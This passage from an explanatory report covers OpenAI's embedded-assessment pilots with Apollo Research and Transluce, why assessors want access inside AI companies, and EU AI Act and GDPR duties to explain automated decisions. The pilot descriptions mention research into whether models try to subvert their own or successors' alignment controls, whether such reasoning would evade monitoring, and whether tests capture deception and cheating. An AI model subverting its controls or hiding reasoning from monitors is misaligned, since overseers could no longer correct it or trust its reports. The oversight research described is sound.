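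OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research nonprofit Transluce. The terms that two of them have published differ from Anthropic's arrangement with METR:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
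| Right to explain its limits | It can describe its conditions and limitations publicly | It can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six will look at training, tests and use inside the company. One of its four questions is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which affects how far a case for deployment can rely on monitoring.

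Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, together with selected tests, many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to what employees have, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that it therefore falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

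Assessors want to work inside AI companies because examining a finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that others depend on procedures, such as whether every use of the model is monitored. It says tests of the final version could not have caught this year's incident at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

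Even with access, an auditor needs a claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards this. Given the images, an auditor could test the aircraft team's 0.6% in an afternoon, but it isn't obvious what result would show that "somewhat unlikely" was wrong.

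### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two main provisions on explanation, and both concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider doesn't necessarily have to explain each decision. An assurance case could supply much of this information.

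Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the organisation that made a decision about them for a clear and meaningful explanation. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to describe what happened inside the network.

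Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The agreement postponed the classification rules too, so probably no one can use Article 86 before the new dates. Providers should confirm the dates in the current text of the Act before relying on them.

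The General Data Protection Regulation already lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company might do this by saying how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation concerns the system's inputs and outputs, so a company can check it by running the system again.

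None of these duties would apply to an intelligence agency's aircraft classifier. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the right to an explanation covers decisions about people, not aircraft. In the field where people first asked for assured AI, the agency that buys the system therefore has to demand the assurance case itself.
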